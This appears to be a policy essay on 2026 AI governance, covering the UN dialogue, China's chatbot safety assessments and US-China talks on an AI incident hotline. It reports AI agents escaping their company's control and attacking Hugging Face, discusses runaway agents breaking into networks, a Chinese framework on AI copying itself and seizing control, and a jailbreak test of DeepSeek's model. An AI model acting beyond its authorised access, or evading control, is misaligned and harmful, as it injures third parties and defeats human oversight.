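The same General Assembly resolution created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, at which all UN members, companies and civil-society groups can speak. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, and the next session is due in New York in 2027. The resolution asks the two co-chairs to summarise the discussion and governments to work towards "common understandings" before a wider UN review of digital policy. The Dialogue cannot make rules or inspect anyone. It is useful because it gives more than 100 countries that belong to none of the smaller groups of AI powers a place to question the countries that build the models.

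The Security Council can, in principle, bind every member state. On 23 September 2026, Altman and Amodei briefed it on the dangers of AI. Jack Clark of Anthropic had also spoken at the Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, where he said that governments could not leave AI development to the private sector alone.

Briefers speak by invitation and have no vote, so the companies do not control the Council. But most of its 15 members have nobody who can check what they hear. Britain could compare Amodei's claims about a model with its own test results, while most of the elected members had to take his word, or Altman's. The heads of two competing companies, one of which had lost control of its agents that summer, were thus among the main sources of expertise for the world's most powerful forum of states. A joint briefing by government testers and members of the UN panel would also have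 been useful.

The Council could not have done much with the information anyway, because the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. The Council can act on frontier AI only where those two already agree.

### China, where the state goes first

China's government took up AI without waiting for institutes and foundations to raise it, and regulated it faster than any other large country did. A 2017 State Council plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and promised laws and ethical rules along the way. Rules on recommendation algorithms followed in 2022, on synthetic images and voices in January 2023, and on generative AI in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared.

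The 2023 rules cover services offered to the public in China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. Guidance issued in 2024 by China's cybersecurity standards committee makes the assessment quite specific:

1. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that cover 31 listed risks.
2. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable.
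3. It also keeps at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those tested.
4. It keeps another 500 that the model should answer, so that a model cannot pass by refusing everything.

The last step is a clever precaution that many Western safety tests lacked at the time. But the first category of risk on the list is content that violates "core socialist values". The tests were designed mainly to control what a chatbot says, so a model could pass them all and still be able to break into computer networks. The rules also exempt systems that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, which leaves China's early law with much the same gap as Europe's.

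The AI Safety Governance Framework from China's standards committee, first published in September 2024 and revised a year later, covers the long-term risk that AI systems could acquire resources, copy themselves and try to take control from people. The revision adds more on keeping people in ultimate control. The framework is not binding, but officials often use such documents to prepare binding standards and rules. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems.

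Private voices do play some part. Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, have met Bengio and other Western researchers since 2023 in privately organised dialogues on catastrophic risk, and the framework's language on loss of control closely resembles theirs. But the state decides which of these ideas to adopt, and nobody in China could run a campaign against its choice like those the two American super PAC networks ran in 2026.

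Abroad, China presents itself as the defender of countries that the AI powers have left out. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. Chinese proposals give the UN the central role and oppose "exclusive" blocs and technological barriers. These positions would appeal to most countries, and also to China's chip buyers, because American export controls are the most important of those barriers. Chinese developers help by giving away their models, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI.

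Outsiders can read China's rules and see which services officials have registered, but they cannot read the security assessments or find out how often officials reject a model or what a company does inside its own laboratory. A Chinese whistleblower or journalist who revealed such information would run much greater risks than an American one.

The open models are a partial remedy, because anyone can download and test them. In September 2025 the American institute CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American industry, so its choice of comparisons deserves some suspicion, but other laboratories could repeat the test. If the result is right, China's compulsory assessment did not make the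 model hard to misuse. As Chinese companies keep more of their best models closed, foreigners will lose this way of checking them.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no follow-up. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After the attack on Hugging Face, the two countries took up AI again. At trade talks on 20 September 2026, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and an emergency line for incidents. *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, in the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報財經新聞, reported that Bessent wanted the two sides to develop a common approach to runaway agents and to attackers who do not work for any state. He also blamed OpenAI's management for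 the attack and said that laboratories could slow down whenever they liked.

China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Using the trade talks helps because senior people from both sides already meet there, but a tariff dispute could now interrupt discussion of AI accidents.

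The presidents met in Washington four days later. Before the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). At the meeting, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump had either misjudged China's position or described only the part he agreed with.

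The two governments' written accounts are closer. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets them side by side:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Emergency line | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

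The White House also claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. It said that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept writing "AI". The difference in wording is harmless as long as both sides mean the same systems, but it could cause trouble if they ever draft a text that limits superintelligence in the narrower sense.

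### What a hotline would need

If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid during a test that went wrong, Chinese officials would see an attack from American computers. In an article quoted by The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the attack was not deliberate. A direct line between the two governments is the easiest available way to help with this problem.

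Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the two governments could use such a channel, they would need to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and employ technical staff to handle the messages. He thinks an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

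The United States is not ready for the first step. No federal rule requires companies to report AI incidents, and OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face to work out that its agents were responsible. If the victim had been Chinese, an American official answering the hotline that week could not have said who was responsible. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, though the rule was not written for runaway agents and a company can report only what it has noticed.

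A hotline is also useful only if the government receiving a call believes it. A government that had launched a deliberate attack could call and claim that an AI agent had escaped. An honest caller would therefore have to share logs or other technical evidence to be believed, which could reveal how its best models work. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

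### Shenzhen, and the exchange due in November

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to share their best practices for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This would be useful because each side can learn from the other's methods without having to trust its figures. It would also be slightly awkward, since no American law requires such tests.

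Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and repeated that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of the guardrails or of when the two countries would negotiate them. Even so, his position had changed considerably from eight weeks earlier, when he wanted to leave everything as it was.

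Bessent claimed one specific result, telling CNBC the presidents had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions and that AI alone should not authorise a major operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The Czech site Centrum.cz reports in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI in general but no military limits. The site also asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Monitoring would be difficult even between allies, because an outside observer cannot easily tell whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation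 or approved it without thinking.

It is uncertain whether the dialogue due by November took place. The presidents touched on AI in Shenzhen, and Bessent had said their conversation would advance the dialogue. But the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported afterwards that the two sides had confirmed a separate session for 27 November. Neither government seems to have announced that it took place. They may have met quietly or postponed it.

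The rivalry continued throughout. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results might already be close to the most the two countries can achieve. He thinks China is close enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up, and so sees any limit as a way of keeping it behind. Chan considers an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future, though he thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the American lead.

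If both are right, an agreement on pace is not possible for now. The hotline and the exchange of testing methods are still possible, because neither requires a country to give up its position in the race. The two presidents may have another chance to settle the details at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
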